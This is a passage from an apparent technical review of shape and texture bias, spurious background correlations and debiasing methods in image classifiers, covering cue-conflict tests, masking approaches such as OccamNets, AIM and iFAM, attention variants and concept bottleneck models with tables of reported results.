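Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in samples of images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between their answers was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The shape bias score also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

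Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images and chose from a list of class names instead of icons.

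The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and EfficientNet is an older one that needs little computation. ViT, DeiT, Swin and this version of CLIP are vision transformers.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
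| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture and 83% on images without global shape, but only 28% on images without local shape. A network that classified mainly by texture should have lost more accuracy without texture than without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a texture bias.

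The evidence against a strong texture bias is good, but the comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven. By the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, so even a model that ignored the arrangement of its patches might do badly on shuffled images. A window 33 pixels wide, like the largest BagNet's, fits entirely inside a 37-pixel tile at only about 2% of positions. The scoring also mattered, because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5. Using the most probable class instead raised the 28% to 36%, though losing local shape still did the most damage.

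### Architecture, training and prompts

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but modern training raised the accuracy kept without local shape from 28% to 62%. The modern recipe trains for longer, with stronger regularisation and more varied alterations to the images. Some of this gain may not reflect a general change in what the network uses, because common alterations, such as blanking out part of an image, resemble shuffled tiles. But the result shows that the receptive field sets only an upper limit on what a network can use, and that training makes a large difference within that limit.

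The plain ViT was close to the ResNet-50 with modern training on every measure, despite having more than three times as many parameters. A vision transformer can also compare distant patches from its first layer onwards, which might be expected to make it depend more on global shape. DeiT and Swin did better without local shape, and EfficientNet did about as badly as the ResNet-50 with basic training. These models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed, and Burgert and colleagues leave the question open.

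Kim and colleagues compared architectures under similar training with a new test, REFINED-BIAS. The test shows a network images that contain only shape or only texture cues, and scores how high it ranks the correct class among all possible answers. Swin and CMT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, recognised shapes better than the plain ViT did. Both combine nearby information before distant information, which suggests that recognising shape takes good local processing as well as a wide view. The cue-conflict test had shown little change for CMT and a lower shape preference for Swin. However, the new test uses separate classes for shape and texture, so it measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one it relies on more when they conflict.

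The training data also affect which features a model relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and satellite images and found that the medical models depended more on colour than models trained on everyday photographs did, while the satellite models depended more on texture. We would expect this from the selection argument. A farm field has no characteristic outline, so a bias towards shape would do little to help a model recognise one.

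#### Steering with language

CLIP came closest to the human results, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to its training on captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network as an encoder to turn images into representations that a language model can use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of such models from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict images. When the models had to choose from a list of classes, their shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50 but below that of humans.

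Much of a vision-language model's shape bias probably comes from its encoder. In a comparison of 11 such models with the encoders they were built on, shape bias differed significantly in only four cases, and was higher in the model than in the encoder in two and lower in the other two.

Prompts could still change which cue a model used. The researchers wrote prompts that asked for a particular cue, for example by telling the model to identify the main shape in the image. They also had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompts, using the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback. Prompting moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little effect on accuracy, and it was often better at increasing the use of texture than of shape. The encoder must therefore pass on information about both cues, and the language model partly determines which one is used. But a prompt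 helps only if the user already knows which cue is core.

### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape-based networks are more robust, because noise and weather disturb textures more than outlines. Their main benchmark evidence came from ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Training on both ordinary and stylised images lowered the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3.

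The network trained only on stylised images fits the argument less well. Despite its shape bias of 81%, its corruption error was 77.3, slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise but did worse on blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. This isn't decisive, because the network was 16 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs, which would raise its error on corrupted ones.

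Stylised training makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to images that vary widely in appearance. To separate these effects, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on edge maps, which are line drawings produced by an edge detector. Edge maps keep the shapes and remove the texture without adding variety of style. The researchers also randomised the average and spread of the edge-map network's internal activity on photographs, which increased shape bias further.

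Each network was a ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes and reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Images used in training besides ordinary photographs | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
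|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. The most robust network was one of the least shape-biased. Every network trained on stylised images was more robust than the networks trained without them, so the variety of styles seems to explain the gain in robustness, with shape bias as a by-product. Readability and robustness could also share a cause.

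A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already compute shape features but give them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and used stylised images to adjust only the parameters that rescale and shift its internal signals. The number of cue-conflict images the network classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

#### Comparing many networks

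*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. The more shape-biased networks were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two networks with modern training recipes had shape biases of 0.13 and 0.17, below the original ResNet-50's 0.21. The network with a shape bias of 0.17 was the best of all 48 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for networks to classify.

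Among networks trained on images altered to cause mistakes, those with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best both on drawings and other unusual depictions and when attacked with new altered images. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on unusual depictions, but not with resistance to corruptions or attacks. A sketch of an elephant has the right shape but the wrong texture, which explains the correlation with accuracy on unusual depictions.

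These correlations depend on the cue-conflict test, which is disputed. Kim and colleagues found that its results change with the choice of models. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the networks that preferred texture were more accurate on ImageNet, but among different architectures trained similarly, those that preferred shape were more accurate. On REFINED-BIAS, networks that preferred shape were more accurate in both comparisons, and the more accurate ResNet-50s were better at recognising both shape and texture. This settles some of the disagreement about accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that preferring shape makes a network robust.

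#### Shape against a colour shortcut

Corruptions also pose a different problem from shortcuts, because fog makes every feature harder to see, whereas a spurious feature stays visible and leads the model to the wrong answer. In *InBiaseD*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022) tested shape information against shortcuts directly. They trained two ResNet-18s together, one on the original images and the other on their edge maps. Extra loss terms pulled the two networks' internal features and predicted probabilities towards each other. At test time they used only the first network, which needs no edge maps.

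The training sets contained photographs with a different tint for each class, handwritten digits whose colours matched their labels, or portraits in which all the women were blond and none of the men were. In each case, the method improved accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer worked. Training used no labels for the spurious feature and no added examples in which it failed, so the gain came directly from a bias towards shape.

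All three shortcuts were colours, though, and an edge map removes most colour information, so the method worked where its bias matched the difference between the core and spurious features. It would be much less likely to help with the white squares that Suhail and Sethi added to their images, because a square has sharp edges. It would also be much less likely to help with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, because trees and shorelines have shapes too.

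## Masks that decide which image regions reach the classifier

The most direct way to deal with a spurious background is to stop it from reaching the classifier. This is easy when someone has outlined the bird in every image, but outlining takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to find the bird using only the class labels.

### Fewer layers and fewer locations

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022), an early attempt, biases a ResNet-18 toward using few layers and few parts of the image. Each block of layers has its own exit, which produces a class activation map, a coarse grid with a score for every class at every location. Averaging each class's scores over the grid gives the exit's prediction. A small gate estimates how likely that prediction is to be right, and the network stops there if the estimate is at least 0.5. Otherwise it continues to the next block.

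The preference for few locations comes from an extra loss. At each location *l*, the map gives every class a probability, and $p_l$ is the probability of the correct class. Wherever $p_l$ is below its average over the image, $\bar{p}$, training pushes the probabilities $c_l$ of all the classes towards being equal:

$$\text{suppression loss} = \sum_{l\,:\,p_l < \bar{p}} \text{KL}\big(c_l \,\|\, \text{equal probabilities}\big)$$

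KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A location that scores every class equally doesn't affect which class the model predicts, so the prediction comes to depend on a smaller area of the image.

The main test was Biased MNIST, in which a handwritten digit sits in one cell of a 5 × 5 grid. Six other properties each match the digit in 95% of training images, including its colour, its size and the letters around it. On test images without these correlations, accuracy rose from 36.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 65.0%. On COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto unrelated scenes, it rose from 35.6% to 43.4%, while accuracy on the backgrounds used in training fell by less than one point. Early exits alone accounted for 11 of the 28 points gained on Biased MNIST but only 1.5 of the 8 gained on COCO-on-Places, where most of the improvement came from suppressing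 locations.

A third dataset, BAR, contains photographs of actions, such as climbing, in different surroundings. Accuracy on it barely changed (51.3% to 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 between runs). Unlike the other two datasets, BAR has no training images in which the shortcut fails. OccamNets give extra weight to images that earlier exits get wrong, but in BAR none of those images can be exceptions to the shortcut.

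The table shows how much more accurate each network was on Biased MNIST images where a given shortcut pointed to the right digit than on images where it didn't.

| Shortcut | ResNet-18 | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the digit | 55.9 points | 32.9 points |
| Colour of the digit | 46.4 points | 34.8 points |
| Background texture | 43.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Colour of the texture | 5.6 points | 2.0 points |
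| Letters around the digit | 11.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Colour of the letters | 9.8 points | −0.4 points |

The OccamNet stopped relying on the letters, which are in other cells, but still relied heavily on the digit's size and colour. Using fewer locations can't remove a shortcut on the object itself. Shrestha and colleagues describe digit shape as the simple rule and the combination of all the cues as the complex one, whereas Shah and colleagues would count colour as simpler than shape. "Simple" in OccamNets means using little depth and little of the image, and this preference helps only if the core feature is compact.

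### How AIM learns its masks

OccamNets discourage the use of most locations but don't cut them off. AIM does, with masks of zeros and ones. Alshami and colleagues added the following steps to an ordinary convolutional network:

1. The original network processes the image in four stages. In ConvNeXt-tiny, the feature maps shrink from a 56 × 56 grid to a 7 × 7 grid, while the features become more abstract.
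2. A second, top-down pathway starts from the 7 × 7 map and works back towards the finer ones. At each stage, a small network called a mask estimator gives every location a score.
3. A Gumbel-softmax step turns the scores into a binary mask *B*. Simple rounding would block learning, since a small change in a score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the rounding to work out how to adjust them.
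4. AIM multiplies the mask by that stage's processed features *T*, which sets the masked locations to zero: $O = T \odot B$.
5. It enlarges the result, adds it to the masked features of the next finer stage, and classifies the image from the final sum. A location is blank in that sum only if the masks of all the stages hide it.

The masks have no labels of their own. They learn from the classification error, which AIM measures at every stage as well as at the end. For the bird datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues added an active-area loss:

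$$\text{active-area loss} = (r - \tau)^2$$

Here *r* is the share of the mask that is open and *τ* is its target. The target falls gradually from 100% to 25% or 35%, so the network has time to adapt before it loses most of the image.

The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny. The grid size indicates how far down the pathway goes. Each pair gives accuracy followed by the energy pointing game score (EPG), the share of a heatmap's total that falls on the bird. Accuracy is worst-group accuracy for the two versions of Waterbirds and plain accuracy for TravelingBirds.

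| Finest mask and target area | Waterbirds, 100% version | Waterbirds, 95% version | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| 28 × 28, 25% | 73.6 / 60.1 | 91.2 / 77.1 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| 28 × 28, 35% | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| 14 × 14, 25% | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| 14 × 14, 35% | 78.1 / 68.5 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 71.0 / 77.7 |

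The best settings raised accuracy from 39.6% to 78.1% on the 100% version, from 81.6% to 92.7% on the 95% version, and from 59.5% to 77.4% on TravelingBirds.

#### More accurate without better heatmaps

Accuracy and the EPG heatmap score did not always improve together. In the second row of masked results, worst-group accuracy on the 100% version rose by 37.5 points while the EPG score stayed at 57.2%. On TravelingBirds, the same setting raised accuracy by 12 points but slightly lowered the EPG score. In a separate series of runs on the 95% version, the network without masks had a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an EPG score of 63.5%. With masks and target areas from 10% to 40%, worst-group accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 94.0%, while the EPG score ranged from 41.7% to 84.3%.

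One possible reason is that the heatmaps, which Alshami and colleagues produced with an explanation method called Grad-CAM, are wrong. Another is that some of the gain doesn't come from hiding the background. A comparison in the same paper supports the second reason. When the researchers placed the masks inside the original network instead of in a top-down pathway, the masks stayed completely open and hid nothing, even with the active-area loss. These networks had EPG scores below 30%, yet their worst-group accuracy on the 95% version was 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 81.6% for the network without masks. The difference could be chance, as the standard deviation was 4.2 points. If it is real, a third to a half of AIM's gain on that dataset may come from something else, such as the extra layers or the training settings.

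In a study with 107 participants, people judged that AIM's heatmaps focused better on the main object than the ordinary network's in 70.7% of comparisons. This doesn't show that people could use the heatmaps to predict or correct a network's mistakes.

The size of the gain also depends on the network. On the 100% version, the better AIM setting raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 41.3% to 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the other setting did no better than the unmasked network. A ResNet-101 gained only about 2 points. We would expect this from the selection argument, because if a mask favors the bird in that dataset, the cause has to be something other than the labels, such as the network's pretraining or the limit on the open area.

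A mask could also do well on Waterbirds just by favouring the middle of the picture. *$A^2$* (2026) reports that a large pretrained vision transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% when each image was cropped to its centre, and 89.9% when the crops were guided by the network's own attention. Alshami and colleagues checked for this bias by cropping ordinary bird photographs so that the bird was off-centre, and AIM still beat the unmasked network by about 2 points. However, those photographs had their natural backgrounds, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain on Waterbirds depends on the birds' position.

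### Late and early masking

OccamNets and AIM both mask feature maps that the network has already computed from the whole image. The features at a bird's location may therefore contain information about the water around it, and masking the other locations doesn't remove that information. The features left after masking determine the answer, but the answer may also depend on parts of the image outside the corresponding regions.

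*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2025) calls this late masking. Its alternative, iFAM, uses two vision transformers, a selector and a predictor. The selector processes the whole image, because finding a bird may require its surroundings, and selects which patches to keep. The predictor then classifies the image using only those patches, which makes this early masking.

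In a transformer, patches exchange information through attention. Each patch compares its query *Q* with the keys *K* of all the patches, and a softmax turns the results into weights for adding up their values *V*. In every layer of the predictor, iFAM adds a mask *M* to the comparison:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V$$

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if patch } i \text{ or patch } j \text{ is hidden} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

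*D* is the length of each query and key. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, and *e* to the power of −∞ is zero, so a hidden patch gets no weight. For example, suppose a patch on the bird has scores of 2 and 1 for two bird patches and 3 for a patch of water. Without the mask, the water gets 67% of the weight. With it, the two bird patches get 73% and 27%, and the water gets none. Since the mask applies in every layer, the water can't affect the prediction through another patch either.

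Aniraj and colleagues trained models to recognise the 200 species in the original CUB photographs, then tested them on Waterbird200, which has the same birds on misleading backgrounds. Some of the masks came from a segmentation model trained on object outlines, and the researchers treated these masks as an oracle, meaning effectively perfect. All the learned masks in the table use four parts.

| Model | Original photographs | Waterbird200 |
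|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen, no mask | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned, no mask | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Oracle mask, applied late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Oracle mask, applied early | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Learned mask, applied late (PDiscoFormer) | 89.1% | 76.0% |
| Learned mask, applied early (iFAM) | 90.1% | 86.1% |

The oracle masks are the best evidence that when a mask is applied matters. Applying them early instead of late raised accuracy on Waterbird200 by 14 points but made almost no difference on the original photographs. iFAM, using only class labels, came close to the early oracle.

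The first two rows concern DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features from unlabelled photographs and underlies all the learned masks here. With frozen weights and no mask, it did slightly better on Waterbird200 than the model with the late oracle mask. Fine-tuning it on the bird photographs made it more accurate on similar photographs but 8 points worse on misleading backgrounds. Yet on MetaShift and the two-class Waterbirds task, fine-tuning DINOv2 without masks beat every earlier debiasing method in the comparison. Much of iFAM's 97.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore comes from the network it starts from.

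On the ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge, iFAM scored 93.5% on backgrounds from the right class and 91.1% on random ones, a gap of 2.4 points. DINOv2 scored 93.1% and 87.1%, a gap of 6.0. iFAM's gap was smaller because it did better on random backgrounds. A larger version of DINOv2 still had a gap of 5.3, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. iFAM's second transformer adds an estimated 30% more computation per image when the object fills about 30% of the picture.

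The tables in this study also list a method called AIM, which uses learned attention weights to pool the features of a frozen network and is unrelated to the masks of Alshami and colleagues. Directly comparing the two papers' results would mean little, because iFAM used a different pretrained network and, on Waterbirds, much larger images.

### Why a selector can choose the wrong region

Early masking prevents hidden patches from influencing the predictor directly, but the selector can still keep patches that are irrelevant to the task. If it learns only from classification errors, it can learn to keep any region that predicts the label, including a patch of water.

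A selector can also encode the label in the mask. Because it has access to the whole image, it could recognise the background and keep an upper-left patch for waterbirds and a lower-right patch for landbirds. The predictor could then infer the label from the patch's position, regardless of its content. This leakage can also occur in text classifiers that select their own rationale.

iFAM tries to prevent both problems with part-shaping losses, which it takes from PDiscoFormer. The selector divides the image into background and a fixed number of foreground parts, then merges the parts into one mask. Each part has a prototype, a typical set of features that the part should match in every image, and all the classes share the same prototypes. The losses also push the prototypes to differ from one another. A part that has to match something similar in every class is presumably harder to use as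 a code for one class.

Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed one element of iFAM at a time. The MetaShift task here is to tell cats from dogs. Dogs are mostly outdoors in the training images, and both animals are indoors in the test images.

| Version | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Soft masks instead of binary ones | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Predictor's weights frozen | 85.0% | 83.7% |
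| No classification loss for the selector | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| No part-shaping losses | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| No second stage | 75.5% | 76.0% |

Removing the second stage reduced performance the most. This turns iFAM into a late-masking model, but it also removes a trained network, so the oracle comparison is better evidence about the timing of masking. Using soft masks, which reduce the weight of the background instead of removing it, reduced performance only slightly. Removing the part-shaping losses reduced it much more, although that comparison also reduced the number of parts from four to one.

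These losses add assumptions about photographs that the class labels don't contain. One loss treats the edges of an image as likely background. This suits pictures of birds and pets, which tend to be near the centre, but Aniraj and colleagues turned it off for chest X-rays, where signs of disease can be near the edge.

### Removing a discovered part

The part-shaping losses don't always work. When Aniraj and colleagues allowed eight parts on MetaShift, one of them consistently covered indoor scenery, probably because most of the cats in training were indoors. Since each part covers roughly the same thing in every image, a person can identify such a part from a few examples and then exclude it everywhere. Excluding this part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining.

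The same repair helped PDiscoFormer less, raising its score from 75.5% to 76.8%, probably because PDiscoFormer applies its mask late, after information about the furniture has spread to the features of the remaining parts. Such a repair works only to the extent that a model's masks show which image regions influence its prediction.

Part removal can also be automated with a program that removes each part in turn, measures accuracy on validation images, and keeps the removals that help. This works only if the validation images expose the shortcut. A second procedure drops individual patches whose features are farther from their part's prototype than is usual in the training images. It is meant to remove unfamiliar background objects that the selector has mistaken for part of the animal. On Waterbird200 it raised accuracy by about half a point to one point. On MetaShift, combining it with part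 removal brought the score to 83.0%.

That is still well below the 88.6% that iFAM reached with four parts and no repair. The extra parts had caused much of the problem, so in this case choosing a better number of parts would have helped more than inspecting and repairing the model. Someone who doesn't know the best number may still need the repair.

### Classifiers that start from objects

Another approach is to divide the image into objects first and classify them separately. Object-centric networks do this with slots, sets of features that each come to represent one object during training. General-purpose segmentation models, which outline objects of almost any kind, can also divide the image. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compared the two as sources of masks for classification on five datasets with misleading backgrounds or accompanying objects, including Waterbirds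 and ImageNet-9. The segmentation model consistently gave more useful masks. This advantage comes partly from extra training data, since such models learn from large collections of outlined objects, and can't be credited to architecture alone.

Even with perfect outlines, a system still has to select the object relevant to the task, which is the same selection problem that arises with features. A photograph may contain a dog, a sofa and a lamp, and the study found masks useful only if a separate step could reliably identify the right object.

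Dividing an image into segments doesn't prevent a classifier from using the background. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested this with a model trained on Waterbirds. In 1,000 test images, the researchers blanked out either everything outside the segments the model normally kept or everything inside them, without changing the model.

| Input | Average | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
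|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.7% | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Only inside the segments | 84.1% | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Only outside the segments | 61.3% | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

Removing the surroundings raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points where bird and background disagreed and lowered it by about 9 points where they agreed. The model had therefore been using the background, even though removing it hardly changed average accuracy. Given only the surroundings, the model behaved as if it were classifying by background, getting over 90% of images right when the surroundings matched the bird and about a third when they didn't. However, the surroundings may have included parts of some birds, because the segments came from the model's own preprocessing.

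### Changes to attention itself

Some researchers have tried to make transformers focus better without a separate mask. In ordinary attention, the softmax gives every patch some positive weight, however low its score. Inhibited self-attention, which van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, based on the way some cells in the visual system suppress the responses of others, subtracts a second set of weights:

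$$\tilde{A} = \max\big(\text{softmax} - \alpha \cdot \text{softmin},\ \epsilon\big)$$

The softmin gives the highest weights to the lowest scores, α is a learned strength that starts at 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. Rescaling then makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and −1, ordinary attention gives weights of 71%, 26% and 4%, while inhibited attention with α = 1 gives 82%, 18% and almost 0%. Inhibition sharpens the differences between the weights the network has learned to assign, so it can suppress the background only if the background already has low scores.

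Van der Wal and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet with and without this change and compared their attention heatmaps with outlines of the objects. The share of the most strongly attended areas that lay on the object rose by more than 25 percentage points. But on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 83.8%, averaged over three runs. With a second type of transformer, it rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy on landbirds on water fell slightly. When the researchers added Chinese watermarks to ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by 9.3 points with inhibition and 10.0 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Attention became much more focused on objects but robustness improved only slightly, the opposite of what happened in some of AIM's settings.

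The effect was clearer in object detection. Moving objects from their normal surroundings onto volcanoes, glaciers and other unlikely backgrounds lowered an ordinary detector's score from 38.2% to 37.5%, while the detector with inhibition stayed at 38.6%. Even the ordinary detector's drop was small, perhaps because a detector has to locate each object and so can rely less on the scene.

*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of attention. Doubly stochastic attention, in which every patch gives out and receives the same total weight, usually kept the largest share of its accuracy when images were foggy. On CIFAR-10, it scored 84.0%, against 81.5% for ordinary attention, when both training and test images were foggy, but the scores were almost equal when only the test images were. Although the paper's full title mentions spurious correlations,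 the reported experiments tested only fog. Giving every patch equal attention might even hurt when the background is spurious, because most of the patches may be background.

A related method changes only the training objective, not the network. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, measured how sensitive a classifier's predicted probabilities were to each pixel, treated the most sensitive areas as foreground, and penalised variation in sensitivity elsewhere. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 points, and heatmaps overlapped slightly more with the objects. But in 9 of 12 settings, deleting the pixels the heatmaps ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more slowly than it did without the method, which suggests those pixels mattered less than they appeared to. Shu did not test the method under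 a distribution shift. Because the foreground is whatever the classifier is already sensitive to, the method could also preserve reliance on a spurious feature.

### Useful backgrounds and misleading objects

Masking the background often removes useful information. If a distant bird is only a dark shape, the sea beneath it is good evidence that it is a gull. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues that training a classifier without backgrounds prevents it from learning cues that it needs when the object is ambiguous. For example, the segment-based classifier lost 9 points on matching backgrounds. If the task is to name the background, as in one of Petryk and colleagues' experiments, a mask that keeps only the bird removes the core feature.

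A mask also can't remove a shortcut on the object it keeps, as with the coloured digits in the OccamNets experiments. In video, the object itself can be the shortcut. In Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips of people handling everyday things, the task is to name the action. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) found little useful information in the backgrounds but concluded that the objects' appearance may be a strong cue. A model could associate an action with the things people usually do it to, and hiding the background would not prevent this. The study therefore hid the objects during some of the training. Covering an object's exact shape worked better than covering a rectangle around it, probably because the outline still carried useful information.

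Relevant and spurious features can be hard to separate in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube, so a classifier can detect the tube instead of the disease. Aniraj and colleagues measured AUC on the worst group. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. PDiscoFormer scored 48.1% and iFAM 65.9%. Removing the part that covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear and collapsed lungs rarely do, raised iFAM's score to 67.3% but lowered its average AUC from 92.1% to 90.6%. Even when the classifier received only the region that experts had marked as diseased, the worst-group score was 72.0%. A tube can pass through the same area as the collapsed lung, and a mask then can't hide the tube without also hiding part of the diseased area.

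## Concept bottlenecks: forcing the decision through named attributes

Whereas a mask limits which parts of an image reach the classifier, a concept bottleneck makes the classifier choose a class using only the scores for a list of named attributes, or concepts. If the list contains only parts and colours of birds, the water behind a duck cannot directly affect the predicted class. It can still have an indirect effect if the network uses the water to decide whether the bird has webbed feet, or if the score for webbed feet also encodes information about things other than feet. Researchers have also put concept bottlenecks into language models and game-playing agents, but most tests with spurious features use images.

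### Training a concept bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues turned ordinary networks into bottlenecks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The part of the network up to that layer, *g*, turns an image *x* into concept scores, and the part after it, *f*, turns the scores into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Each training image needs a class label *y* and a label *c* for every concept. A task loss measures errors in the class and a concept loss measures errors in the concepts. There are three ways to combine them:

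- **Independent** training fits the two parts separately. The second part learns from the true concept labels, although in use it receives predicted scores.
- **Sequential** training fits the first part, then trains the second part on the scores that the first one produces.
- **Joint** training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum:

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

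The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for the 200 bird species. Because the original annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes.

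### Results on TravelingBirds

On ordinary bird photographs, the bottlenecks made more errors than a standard network. On TravelingBirds, with its misleading backgrounds, they made fewer.

| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on TravelingBirds | Average concept error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
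| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The gain of 13 to 15 points came without anyone inspecting or editing the models between training and testing. But the bottlenecks still misclassified about half the birds. Their concept error of 7% means about 8 wrong attributes per bird, roughly twice as many as on ordinary photographs.

Koh and colleagues say the gain comes from species sharing attributes. Suppose that 20 of the 200 species have red wings, and that one of them always appears on a forest path. In training, forest paths have a correlation of 1 with that species but only about 0.21 with red wings, because the other 19 red-winged species appear elsewhere.

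The network can still use the background as a shortcut. In the training set, each kind of place identifies a species and the species determines every attribute, so the background predicts red wings perfectly. But the network would have to learn 20 kinds of place to use this shortcut, whereas one rule about wing colour covers all 20 species. The bottleneck therefore makes the shortcut more complicated but no less accurate. The bottleneck should help much less when few classes share an attribute, or when the classes that share it also share a background. In Waterbirds, for instance, webbed feet are correlated with water backgrounds almost as strongly as the label "waterbird" is.

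The gain may also come partly from the attribute labels rather than the bottleneck. A multitask network in the same study predicted both species and attributes, without basing either prediction on the other. It had the lowest error on ordinary photographs (16.2%), but the TravelingBirds comparison did not include it.

### A test with music

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, made part of the missing comparison, using networks that rate the emotions in film music. Their interpretable model is a linear concept bottleneck. It predicts seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then computes ratings for eight emotions, including fear and tenderness, as weighted sums of those seven.

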